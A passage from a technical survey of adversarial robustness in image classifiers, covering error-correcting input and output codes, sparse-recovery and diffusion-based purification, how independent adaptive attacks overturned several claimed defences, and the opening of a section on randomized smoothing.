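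The correlation is good evidence that high dimension and fragility go together, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. The search began with random noise, which already varies in every direction. If a small change is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the altered images will still vary in nearly every direction. The high dimension may therefore result from the closeness it is supposed to explain. The comparison with photographs also exaggerates the difference from human vision, because people can recognise a cat in a noisy picture that no photograph collection contains.

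Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances in a simplified model with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, where each region is an ellipsoid. The typical distance from a random image to the region falls from about 22 to about 7 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Even 7 is four times 1.74, the length of the largest change that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of the compression account, though it concerns compressible weights instead of a short summary. A layer's weights are compressible if a few neurons or a few directions account for most of their total strength. For example, suppose two layers each turn 100 numbers into 100 numbers. The first preserves the size of changes in every direction, while the second multiplies changes in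 one direction by 10 and removes all the rest. The root-mean-square size of a random change stays the same in both layers. A change chosen along the amplified direction also keeps its size in the first layer but becomes ten times as large in the second.

The team made networks more compressible in several ways, and the networks became easier to attack, as the theory predicts. This happened even when the team trained them on attacked images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed the suspected cause directly. It shows that compression of this kind can make a network more fragile, but not that it accounts for most of the fragility of ordinary networks.

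Networks can also compress by superposition, representing more concepts than they have dimensions. Three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A change of size 1 towards one concept then lowers the readings for the other two by 0.5 each, so an attacker can affect a concept by changing its neighbours. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) showed that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, using synthetic tasks where the amount of superposition could be controlled exactly.

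Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial models, changing the superposition changes the robustness, and training for robustness changes the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the second effect. This is weaker evidence that superposition makes real networks fragile, since the training could reduce superposition and fragility separately.

Another explanation is that networks rely on features that predict the label but are easy to alter, like the overall brightness of the line pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this doesn't explain every attack. It distinguishes attacks that add or remove such features from "adversarial bugs", which fool the network without doing either. If both kinds are common, a network that stopped using fragile features would still be vulnerable to adversarial bugs.

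## Building redundancy into inputs and outputs

A code protects a message because the sender adds redundancy before any noise arrives. A designer who controls how an AI system's inputs are made can add redundancy to them in the same way. Otherwise, the designer can give each possible answer a long codeword and train the system to predict it bit by bit. Coding the input has been proven to work only for a narrow family of networks. Coding the output can be used with ordinary photographs, but there is no such proof for it, and the best-known version failed under a stronger attack.

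### Coding the input

*CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies neurons whose inputs are all +1 or −1. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. The paper's main result covers neurons whose weights are also +1 or −1, as in binarized neural networks.

In the paper's smallest example, a neuron outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, and a sum of 0 counts as +1. For the input (1, −1, 1), the sum is −1, so the output is −1. If the third input is erased and counts as 0, the sum rises to 0 and the output wrongly becomes +1. Every neuron whose output can change has this weakness, because some pair of inputs with different outputs differs in a single bit, and erasing that bit makes the two inputs identical.

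The remedy is to add a parity bit, r = x₁x₂x₃. The coded neuron outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + r. For (1, −1, 1), r is −1 and the sum is −2. Losing any one of the four values changes the sum by 1, so the sum stays negative. For the other seven inputs, losing one value also leaves the sign unchanged.

This works because changing one input moves the original sum by 2 and reverses the parity. The sums closest to the threshold, here +1 and −1, therefore have opposite parities. If its weight has the right sign, the parity bit pushes them apart to +2 and −2. All other sums are at least 3 from the threshold, so the parity bit can't bring them closer than 2. One extra bit protects a neuron with n inputs against any single erasure, while repeating every input would take n extra bits. All neurons in a layer can share the parity bit, and only the sign of its weight differs between them.

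A flip does twice as much damage as an erasure. If x₂ flips to +1 in the example, the coded sum rises from −2 to 0 and the output is wrong, so a single parity bit doesn't protect against flips. Sending all four values twice doubles the sum to −4, and one flip then leaves it at −2. With k copies of the coded input, the neuron withstands e flips and s erasures whenever

2e + s < 2k.

This is the condition for an error-correcting code with minimum distance 2k. Protecting a neuron with 1,000 inputs against one flip takes 2,002 bits, compared with 3,000 for sending every input three times.

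The encoder has to run before the perturbation occurs. Suppose x₂ flips first and the encoder then computes the parity of (1, 1, 1). It gets r = 1, the sum is 2, and the neuron outputs +1. The neuron has received a valid codeword for the wrong input, and extra copies would contain the same error.

Raviv and colleagues therefore imagine adding redundancy to the physical object, such as extra marks on a stop sign that help a car recognise it despite a sticker. They report no experiment with such a sign. A road authority could print the marks, but nobody can add redundancy to a photograph that someone has already altered. An attacker can also cover or change the marks, which counts towards the limit. The method is easier to apply to hardware faults inside a network, because each layer can compute a parity bit for the next one. The bit protects against faults that occur after it is computed.

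The proof holds only for a limited number of flipped bits, which is a poor match for small changes to a photograph. If a system stores each colour value as eight bits, raising one value from 127 to 128 changes 01111111 to 10000000, so a change of 1/255 of the full range flips all eight bits. Raviv and colleagues also leave open how to extend the method to neurons with smooth outputs, which are common in modern networks.

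### Giving each class a codeword

Most designers can't apply an error-correcting code to the input, but they can choose how the system represents its answers. An ordinary classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, and each class's label is a string of ten bits, with a 1 in that class's position and 0s elsewhere. Any two labels differ in only two positions, so this code can't correct even one wrong bit.

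Error-correcting output codes use labels that lie farther apart. Each class gets a codeword, and each position in the codewords defines a yes-or-no question. For example, one binary classifier might learn to answer 1 for cats, ships and frogs and 0 for everything else. The system outputs the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted bits. Dietterich and Bakiri popularised the method in the 1990s as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

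A suitable code for ten classes has length 16 and minimum distance 8. Each codeword lists the values of a function

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ (mod 2)

at all 16 settings of the four bits x₁ to x₄. The five coefficients give 32 codewords, of which the designer uses ten. Two different functions of this kind disagree at either 8 or all 16 settings, so the decoder can correct any three wrong bits. By the Plotkin bound, no 16-bit code for ten classes has a larger minimum distance.

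Suppose each of the 16 classifiers is wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The chance of more than three wrong bits is

1 − (0.9¹⁶ + 16 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁵ + 120 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁴ + 560 × 0.1³ × 0.9¹³) ≈ 0.07.

A 32-bit code with distance 16 can correct up to seven wrong bits, and more than seven are wrong only about 1.2% of the time. Longer codes therefore help a great deal if the errors are independent.

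Longer codes may not help at all if the classifiers' errors occur together. Suppose that 20% of inputs each cause errors in half of the classifiers, and the rest cause none. Each classifier can still have an error rate of 10%, but on those inputs more bits are wrong than the code can correct, whether it has 16 bits or 32.

An attacker tries to cause this kind of joint error. If two 16-bit codewords differ in eight bits, flipping five of those bits in the correct codeword leaves a string five bits from it and three bits from the wrong one. The decoder then changes the remaining three bits to match the wrong codeword and outputs the wrong class.

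A badly chosen code can make its classifiers more likely to err together. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, give an example of three classes with the codewords 1010, 1101 and 0001. The third classifier should output 1 only for the first class, and the fourth should output 0 only for the first class, so they solve the same problem. An input of the first class that fools one will probably fool the other, changing the output from 1010 to 1001. That string is two positions from the right codeword but only one from each of the others.

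### The 57% claim and its re-evaluation

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) proposed output codes as a defence against attacks. A single network's bit errors tend to occur together, which reduces the effective distance between codewords, so they used four separate networks that each predict a quarter of the bits. They did not train any of the networks on attacked images.

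They reported these results on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031:

| Model | Unperturbed images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Two networks, ordinary labels | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| Four networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Four networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
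| Network trained on attacked images | 87.1% | 47.0% |

If these numbers were right, output codes would beat training on attacked images without lowering accuracy on clean ones. But even in this test, neither the code alone nor splitting ordinary labels between two networks helped much. The large gain came only when Verma and Swami combined the code with separate networks.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, saw a warning sign in the defence's accuracy of nearly 40% on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5. At that distance, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier's single answer for that grey image is right for only about a tenth of the digits. The original attack must have missed many perturbations that work. Verma and Swami had taken the same results as evidence of real robustness,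 because accuracy fell as the perturbations grew.

The attack's arithmetic hid the weakness. The program turned the networks' scores into a measure of error by applying a squashing function, a logarithm, a function that produces probabilities, and another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable, meaning small rounding errors can ruin the result. For instance, the squashing function tanh turns a score of 10 into about 0.999999996. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, and the computed slope becomes 0. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, even though a change to the picture could still lower the score and flip the bit.

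Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function and the logarithm that followed it, and replaced the measure of error with a more stable one. These changes alone brought accuracy below 20%. They then aimed separately at each of the nine wrong classes, repeated every attempt from five random starting points, and counted an attempt as successful if it worked at any step. These techniques, all of which already existed, brought accuracy below 5% at the same limit of 0.031.

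*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It introduced an attack that pushes the input towards a chosen wrong class and takes the coded outputs into account. The attack succeeded at a high rate against the coded classifiers.

Ensembles of networks without output codes did no better when Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated them. One defence trained its networks to give different predictions for the incorrect classes, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48% to 0% at a perturbation distance of only 0.01. Another combined networks with different numerical precision and kept 1.5% accuracy at a distance of 0.031.

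### Later designs

Later designers tried to make the binary classifiers differ more from one another. Song and colleagues built ECNN, which has 30 binary classifiers. They chose a code whose codewords lie far apart and whose yes-or-no questions overlap as little as possible. During training, they also discouraged each classifier from relying on features useful to the others. They reported 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images perturbed at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.04, compared with 85.1% on clean images.

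Their attack was probably too weak. It left out the unstable logarithm and used the stable measure of error, as the 2020 re-evaluation recommends. Yet Verma and Swami's 16-bit model still had 63.1% accuracy against it at a distance of 0.04, although the re-evaluation had used these two steps to bring the same design below 20% at a smaller distance. The claim for ECNN is also hard to reconcile with Tramèr's later audit of detectors, in which the best classifier had 59% accuracy at a distance of 10/255, or about 0.04.

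ECNN's networks also share most of their layers. When Song and colleagues gave every classifier its own layers, accuracy under attack fell from 71.6% to 51.1%, which they attribute to overfitting in the much larger model. Still, if the robustness came from having separate networks, one would expect accuracy to rise.

Gupta and Amin (2020), in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, treat the choice of code as an optimisation problem. Ten classes allow 511 different yes-or-no questions. Their program selects up to 20 of these, rules out pairs of questions that are too similar, and makes the smallest distance between codewords as large as possible. A separate network answers each question. Every two of the resulting codewords differ in 10 bits, so the decoder can correct four wrong bits.

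Gupta and Amin used the same smooth scores for the attack and for the system's answers to avoid hiding the gradient. Their classifier kept 16.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 0.27% for an ordinary network of similar capacity. This gain is more believable than those claimed for the earlier designs, but the system still misclassified most attacked images. Accuracy on clean images was only 76.25%. The attack used just 30 steps, and accuracy fell only from 24% to 16% as the limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255. This slow decline could mean that the attack missed some perturbations.

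*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, by Fentham, Parker and Ryan, combines correction with rejection. Their system, RMAggNet, uses the 16-bit code described above and trains a separate network for each bit. It corrects up to three wrong bits and rejects the input if every class's codeword differs from the output by more than three bits. The designer can allow fewer corrections, which turns some wrong answers into rejections.

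Rounding the networks' scores to bits blocks the gradient, so Fentham and colleagues replaced the final decoding step with a small neural network when they computed the attack. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, RMAggNet classified 18.5% of images correctly, rejected 12.9% and misclassified 68.6%. When it was limited to one correction, wrong answers fell to 43.5%, but it also rejected 40% of clean images. RMAggNet still did better than 16 ordinary networks that vote on the class, which misclassified nearly 99%. A single network trained to give low confidence on attacked images misclassified only 1% but rejected all the rest.

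| Design | ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 | Right answers in the designers' own test | Independent adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Swami, 32-bit code | 0.031 | 57.4% | below 5% |
| Gupta and Amin | 0.031 | 16.5% | none known |
| Song and colleagues (ECNN) | 0.04 | 71.6% | none known |
| Fentham and colleagues (RMAggNet) | 0.05 | 18.5% | none known |

*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports gains from training binary classifiers independently. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, learn the codewords from the data and report better robustness than two baselines on four datasets. These results also come from the designers' own tests. As of 2026, no output-code defence is known to have kept its claimed accuracy under an independent adaptive attack.

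### How many bits one change can flip

The minimum distance between codewords determines how many wrong bits the decoder can correct, but it doesn't limit how many bits a single change to the input can flip. In a noisy channel, each additional error normally needs another disturbance, but the binary classifiers in an output code all receive the same image, so one change to it can cause several errors.

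Their errors cluster even without an attack. Fentham and colleagues report RMAggNet's accuracy on clean images for different numbers of allowed corrections, which shows how often a given number of bits is wrong. The last column below gives the results expected if each bit were independently wrong 8.9% of the time, a rate chosen to match the first row.

| Wrong bits out of 16 | Clean CIFAR-10 images | With independent errors |
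|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| 4 or more | 22.9% | 4.7% |

Four or more bits are wrong almost five times as often as they would be if errors were independent. This must be partly because some pictures are difficult for every classifier, and training the classifiers separately can't change that.

An attacker can coordinate the errors much more precisely. In the test at 0.05, RMAggNet's 16 bits exactly matched another class's codeword for 25.3% of images. Since codewords differ in at least eight positions, at least eight separately trained networks must have been wrong at once on each of these images. Turning off error correction wouldn't have exposed these attacks, because the received string was already a valid codeword.

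Even classifiers that have nothing in common offer limited protection. Suppose each bit comes from a linear classifier, the classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the picture lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from every boundary. Flipping one bit takes a change just over 1 long. Flipping five takes a change just over √5, or 2.24, because the attacker can combine the five steps into one diagonal step. A code that makes the attacker flip five bits instead of one therefore only slightly more than doubles the length of the change needed. If the five classifiers have the same weights, a change just over 1 long flips all five bits.

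A larger minimum distance between codewords doesn't ensure more robustness. On handwritten digits with perturbations of size 0.3, Gupta and Amin's code, whose codewords are all 10 apart, kept 4.8% accuracy, while a standard code with distances from 8 to 14 kept 16.3%. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255, their code did better, with 16.5% accuracy compared with 11.6% for the standard one.

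Verma and Swami argued that the distance between codewords affects how large an input change an attack needs. A small change δ moves the scores by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of their slopes at the original picture, so the movement is at most about ‖J‖ × ‖δ‖. Codewords that are farther apart require a larger movement of the scores, and hence a larger δ, as long as ‖J‖ stays about the same, which they observed on several datasets. But ‖J‖ could stay about the same and still be large, so that a small δ could move the scores a long way. The slopes at the original picture also don't limit the slopes farther away, where an attack may reach.

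*HiER-BLS* (2026) uses output codes to protect a model against errors in its weights caused by faulty hardware. It finds that robustness depends on how far these errors move the outputs relative to the decoding boundaries.

An output code would guarantee the right class for every input in the perturbation set if the designer could prove, for a particular picture, that no allowed change makes more than three of the 16 bits wrong. Any classifier that is already wrong on the clean picture counts toward those three. The code reduces the number of binary classifiers that need a certificate from 16 to 13, but it does not make any of those 13 robust.

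## Restoring the input before the model reads it

A system can try to undo a perturbation even if nobody added redundancy to the input beforehand. It restores the input, then passes the restored version to the model, which is often an existing classifier that needs no retraining. If only a few pixels of an image are corrupted, a theorem limits how far the restored image can be from the original. Newer methods use diffusion models, and the evidence on how well they work comes mainly from attacking them.

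### Solving for the image and the corruption together

A frequency transform, such as the discrete cosine transform, represents an image of n pixels as n coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. Natural images usually have a few large coefficients and many close to zero, which is why JPEG can compress them. An image is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are nonzero.

Suppose an attacker changes up to t pixels of a k-sparse image by any amount. The system receives

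x' = Fa + e,

where a is the list of coefficients, F is the matrix that turns them into pixels, and e is the corruption, which is zero except at the changed pixels. There are n equations and 2n unknowns, so many combinations of a and e fit. But if k and t are small enough, only one of them has at most k nonzero coefficients and at most t changed pixels.

This is because a few wave patterns can't add up to an image that is nonzero at only a few pixels. Suppose a second pair, b and g, also gives x'.

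1. Then F(a − b) = g − e. The left side combines at most 2k wave patterns, and the right side is nonzero at no more than 2t pixels.
2. If no entry of F has a square larger than c/n, the squared value of F(a − b) at any one pixel is at most 2ck/n × ‖a − b‖².
3. The 2t pixels together therefore hold at most 4ckt/n × ‖a − b‖². But F preserves length, so they must hold all of ‖a − b‖².
4. If 4ckt < n, this is possible only when a = b, and then e = g.

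For the Fourier transform, c is 1, so the solution is unique for an image with 10,000 pixels and 50 nonzero coefficients if at most 49 pixels were changed.

Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao linked sparse signals to error correction in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005). In their setting, a sender turns a message of real numbers into a longer list, and the channel changes some entries by arbitrary amounts. The receiver picks the message that makes the sum of the absolute errors smallest, which is a linear program. Candès and Tao proved that this recovers the message exactly if few enough entries are wrong and a condition called restricted isometry holds. A matrix A meets this condition with constant δ if

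(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every sparse v, so it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, prove that the matrix combining a and e into x' has this property with δ = √(ckt/n).

### Iterative hard thresholding

Knowing that there is only one solution doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Dhaliwal and Hambrook analyse a method called iterative hard thresholding, which Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, had used to defend image classifiers. It starts with a = 0 and e = 0 and improves both in rounds. Each round uses the estimates from the previous one:

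1. Subtract the estimated corruption from x', compute the coefficients of the result, keep the k largest and set the others to zero.
2. Subtract the estimated image from x', keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the corruption and set the others to zero.

For example, suppose an image has eight pixels, each with brightness 50, and an attacker raises the first to 130. With k = t = 1, the largest coefficient is always the one for constant brightness, so step 1 amounts to taking an average.

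| Round | Estimated brightness | Estimated change to the first pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 130.0 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 49.2 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 80.8 |
| True value | 50 | 80 |

Real images are only approximately sparse, so the method aims for aₖ, the k largest coefficients of the original. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove that if ρ = √(27ckt/n) is below 1, the estimate after T rounds satisfies

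‖a_T − aₖ‖ ≤ ρ^T × √(‖aₖ‖² + ‖e‖²) + τ‖a − aₖ‖.

The first term shrinks towards zero with more rounds, however large the corruption is. The second term remains and is proportional to the detail that the k largest coefficients leave out. The factor τ is about 3.8 when ρ is 0.5.

### The break on handwritten digits

Bafna and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to their 40 largest cosine coefficients. They then attacked the network, restored the attacked digits with iterative hard thresholding and classified them. With 55 of the 784 pixels changed, accuracy was 31.1% without restoration and 77.7% with it.

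The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It requires 27ckt < n, and c is at least 1 for any transform of this kind. With k = 40, a single changed pixel makes the left side at least 27 × 40 = 1,080, while n is only 784. The method may still work on digits, since it worked for the eight pixels above, which also violate the condition. Dhaliwal and Hambrook have a second version that allows more changed pixels, but its error bound includes more than twice the length of the corruption, so the restored image could be farther from the original than the attacked one was.

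Tramèr and colleagues found the claimed accuracy improbable, because changing about 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The original test had also attacked only the classifier. The restoration step has a usable gradient, but Bafna and colleagues believed it did not, so they thought it unclear how anyone would attack the full system. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack on the restoration step and the classifier together, and it succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network.

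Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the restored image is close to the compressed original. The classifier must also label every image within that distance correctly, which the theorem does not guarantee. If the restored image can be up to 2 away and the classifier is certified only up to 1.5, an attacker may find a perturbation that leaves a small error after restoration and still changes the label. Certifying the classifier up to a radius of 2 would prevent this.

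Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that some misclassified images might remain within the distance. They proposed starting the method from random values so that an attacker couldn't predict the restored image. This would probably add little protection because, by the same theorem, the influence of the starting point shrinks with every round. For an exactly sparse image, every starting point leads to the same result.

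Restoration is harder still when the attacker changes every pixel slightly. For a change of ℓ2 length η to a sparse image, Dhaliwal and Hambrook guarantee that a related method returns an image within 6η of the original, although the attacked image was already within η. Bafna and colleagues note that no algorithm can give a good solution for ℓ∞ changes in general. An attacker can add a faint pattern made of the same frequencies as the image, which produces another sparse image with no sign of corruption.

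A printed patch is easier to locate, since all the changed pixels lie together. Bafna and colleagues tested a round patch designed to make classifiers label images as toasters, about 80 pixels wide on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Their program tried each possible position and kept the one where the rest of the picture was sparsest. On 700 photographs, the patch reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and restoration raised it to 59.7%. The patch wasn't designed to survive restoration, so this result has the same weakness as the one for digits.

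### Adding noise and removing it again

Most recent restoration methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. Researchers call a model used this way a purifier. The best-known one is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022).

1. Add Gaussian noise ε to the received image: x_t = √ᾱ_t × x' + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so a larger t leaves less of the image.
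2. Run the denoiser backwards from step t to step 0. At each step s, it computes

   x_{s−1} = (x_s − (1 − α_s)/√(1 − ᾱ_s) × ε_θ(x_s, s)) / √α_s + σ_s z.

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_s, z is a small amount of fresh noise scaled by σ_s, and ᾱ_s is the product α₁ × … × α_s.
3. Classify the result.

The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the denoiser then reconstructs a natural image. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of attacked and clean images become more similar as more noise is added to both. However, *NADD* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the restored image will belong to the same class as the original. With enough noise, a denoiser could turn an image of a cat into a natural image of a dog.

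At moderate noise levels, the added noise does not fully hide an attack, so the defence depends on the denoiser to remove it. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.9 and an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, or about 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models usually use. Step 1 shrinks this change to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. But over all 3,072 values, the perturbation has a length of 3.3, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in its direction. Reducing that ratio to one would require lowering ᾱ_t to about 0.08, which leaves 28% of the picture's contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96.

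*ADBM* (2024) found that as DiffPure added more noise, its accuracy on clean images fell continuously while its accuracy under attack rose. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), Pei, Lyu and colleagues argue that no single noise level can both remove the perturbation and preserve the content, so they add strong noise only to the regions that most influence the classifier and weak noise elsewhere. An attacker may be able to influence which regions get strong noise, because the system identifies them from the attacked image.

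A system that uses a denoiser and votes over many noisy copies of an input can have a mathematical guarantee. DiffPure, which classifies a single restored image, does not.

### What stronger attacks left of DiffPure's robustness

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which would still be close to the current record of 73.71% for a trained classifier. But their attack used only estimated gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that computing a gradient through the whole purifier takes a lot of memory, and that the gradient can vanish or explode over the many denoising steps. The noise also changes the gradient from run to run.

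*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recommended computing the full gradient and averaging it over many random runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that this reduced the estimate to 46.84%. A similar attack in *ADBM* gave an estimate of 45.83%.

DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, improves on this averaging. A perturbation may fool the system for some random draws but not others, and DiffHammer concentrates on the draws where purification is vulnerable. In *FlowPure* (2025), Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues used it on random samples of 512 CIFAR-10 pictures and submitted each attacked picture ten times.

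| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original test, estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| Full gradients, Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| Full gradients, *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| DiffHammer, average of ten submissions | 40.64% |
| DiffHammer, right in all ten submissions | 17.70% |

Differences of a few points mean little because the tests used different settings and small samples. The drop from 40.64% to 17.70% matters more because both figures come from the same test. The pictures that failed at least once gave the right result in only about 28% of submissions on average, so an attacker who can resubmit a picture usually needs only a few tries. Liu and Wei cite 16.8%, close to the 17.70% figure, for an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance.

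The randomness also affects users who submit clean pictures. In the same study, the classifier alone labelled 95.81% of clean pictures correctly. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy fell to 89.99%, and only 73.69% of the pictures were labelled correctly all ten times they were submitted.

Purifiers do much better against attackers who don't know about them. DiffPure kept 89.10% accuracy when Collaert and colleagues aimed a standard attack at the classifier alone. Their purifier, FlowPure, learns from pairs of attacked and clean pictures to turn the attacked picture into the clean one. A version without random noise reached 92.23% in this test and 96.00% on clean pictures, slightly more than the classifier alone. DiffHammer reduced that version's accuracy to 1.17%, while another version, which adds noise, kept 43.12% on average and 21.87% over all ten submissions.

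Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested is practical against a fully informed attacker, and suggest that research focus on attackers unaware of the purifier. But an attacker may need to know only that some purifier is in place. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations of at most 4/255 against one diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including a blurring filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Every test used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so the experiment shows that keeping the purifier secret helps little under that condition.

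### Purified images are not the originals

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images farther from the originals, although Nie and colleagues had described their method as recovering clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and the average ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.031 to 0.316. A standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distances also grew on ImageNet, with denoisers that use no random noise, and when the perturbation was random instead of adversarial.

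This helps explain why some older attacks make purifiers look more robust than they are. The derivative substitution described at the beginning of the report works only if cleaning leaves a picture nearly unchanged, which a diffusion model doesn't do. In the tests by Collaert and colleagues, DiffPure's average accuracy was 71.74% under this kind of attack and 40.64% under DiffHammer.

A purifier can improve robustness without returning the original input. Liu and Wei took pictures scattered around a clean one, at a typical distance of 1.00 from their centre, and purified them all with the same random numbers. The purifier moved the whole group and reduced that distance to 0.24. This helps a classifier, which then has smaller differences to tolerate, as long as the new location still belongs to the right class. When each run used fresh random numbers, the distance rose to 3.28, so most of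 the variation came from the purifier's own noise.

Liu and Wei therefore divide the measured robustness into a genuine part, which remains when the attacker knows the random numbers, and a part that depends on the attacker not knowing them. Purifiers that shrink the neighbourhood more have more genuine robustness. But the shrinking mainly affects changes that make a picture look unnatural. Changes that turn one natural-looking picture into another largely survive, including some that alter what the picture shows.

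Wang and colleagues also conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation. They added random patterns of ±16/255 to images and recorded how each point of the purified output responded. At some points, the purifier suppressed the change or shifted the output in the same direction every time. At others, the output still depended on the added pattern, and an attacker can use those points. The maps of these points were similar for blurring filters, JPEG and diffusion models, which fits the finding that attacks transfer between them. The maps don't measure how far the purified output is from the clean image, so they support the conclusion less directly than Liu and Wei's distances do.

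### Restoring an image by compressing it

Lossy compression can also act as a purifier. The system compresses and decompresses the image before classifying it, in the hope that compression will discard the perturbation. Ordinary JPEG doesn't achieve this. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that, with JPEG, a classifier labelled 70.30% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but only 5.19% after an adaptive attack at 4/255.

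Neural compression models that produce realistic pictures worked better. Such a model may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate a plausible one when it decompresses the image. In one model, CRDR, the user can set the degree of realism. Under ten-step attacks at 4/255, accuracy was 16.30% at low realism and 34.50% at high realism.

Räber and colleagues tested whether these models seem robust only because they hide the gradient an attacker needs. A different model, Hyperprior, had seemed almost immune to a direct attack, with 78.84% accuracy. Replacing its gradient with random numbers made almost no difference, so the real gradient had been useless to the attacker. When the team instead used the gradient of a second network trained to imitate the compression, accuracy fell to 0.98%. Against CRDR at 4/255, this method was less effective than an attack with CRDR's own gradient,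 so CRDR's robustness doesn't seem to come mainly from a hidden gradient.

Longer attacks still removed much of it. These results come from 5,000 photographs:

| CRDR setting | Clean accuracy | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 7.68% | 1.52% |
| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

High realism helps partly because it damages clean images less. But after 400 attack steps at 4/255, the high-realism setting also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. Realism therefore makes the attack harder, though the system still misclassifies four out of five photographs.

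The paper compares CRDR with diffusion purifiers at 4/255 and finds similar robustness, with 35.88% for CRDR, 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's improved version. All three figures come from attacks of only ten steps, so they are probably too high. In a small test at 8/255, the team reduced the accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier to about 20%. CRDR's clearest advantage is speed. It processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's method takes more than an hour on the same graphics card.

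Because compression is fast, it is also easier to attack thoroughly, so its measured robustness is more trustworthy than that of a slow purifier. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench classifiers that had already been trained to be robust, it lowered the accuracy of all of them.

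## Voting over noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. If that class's share of the votes is large enough, provably no change to the input below a certain ℓ2 norm can make another class win. Purification that relies on a single restored image lacks this guarantee.

### The algorithm

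Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + n) = c], where n ~ N(0, σ²I).

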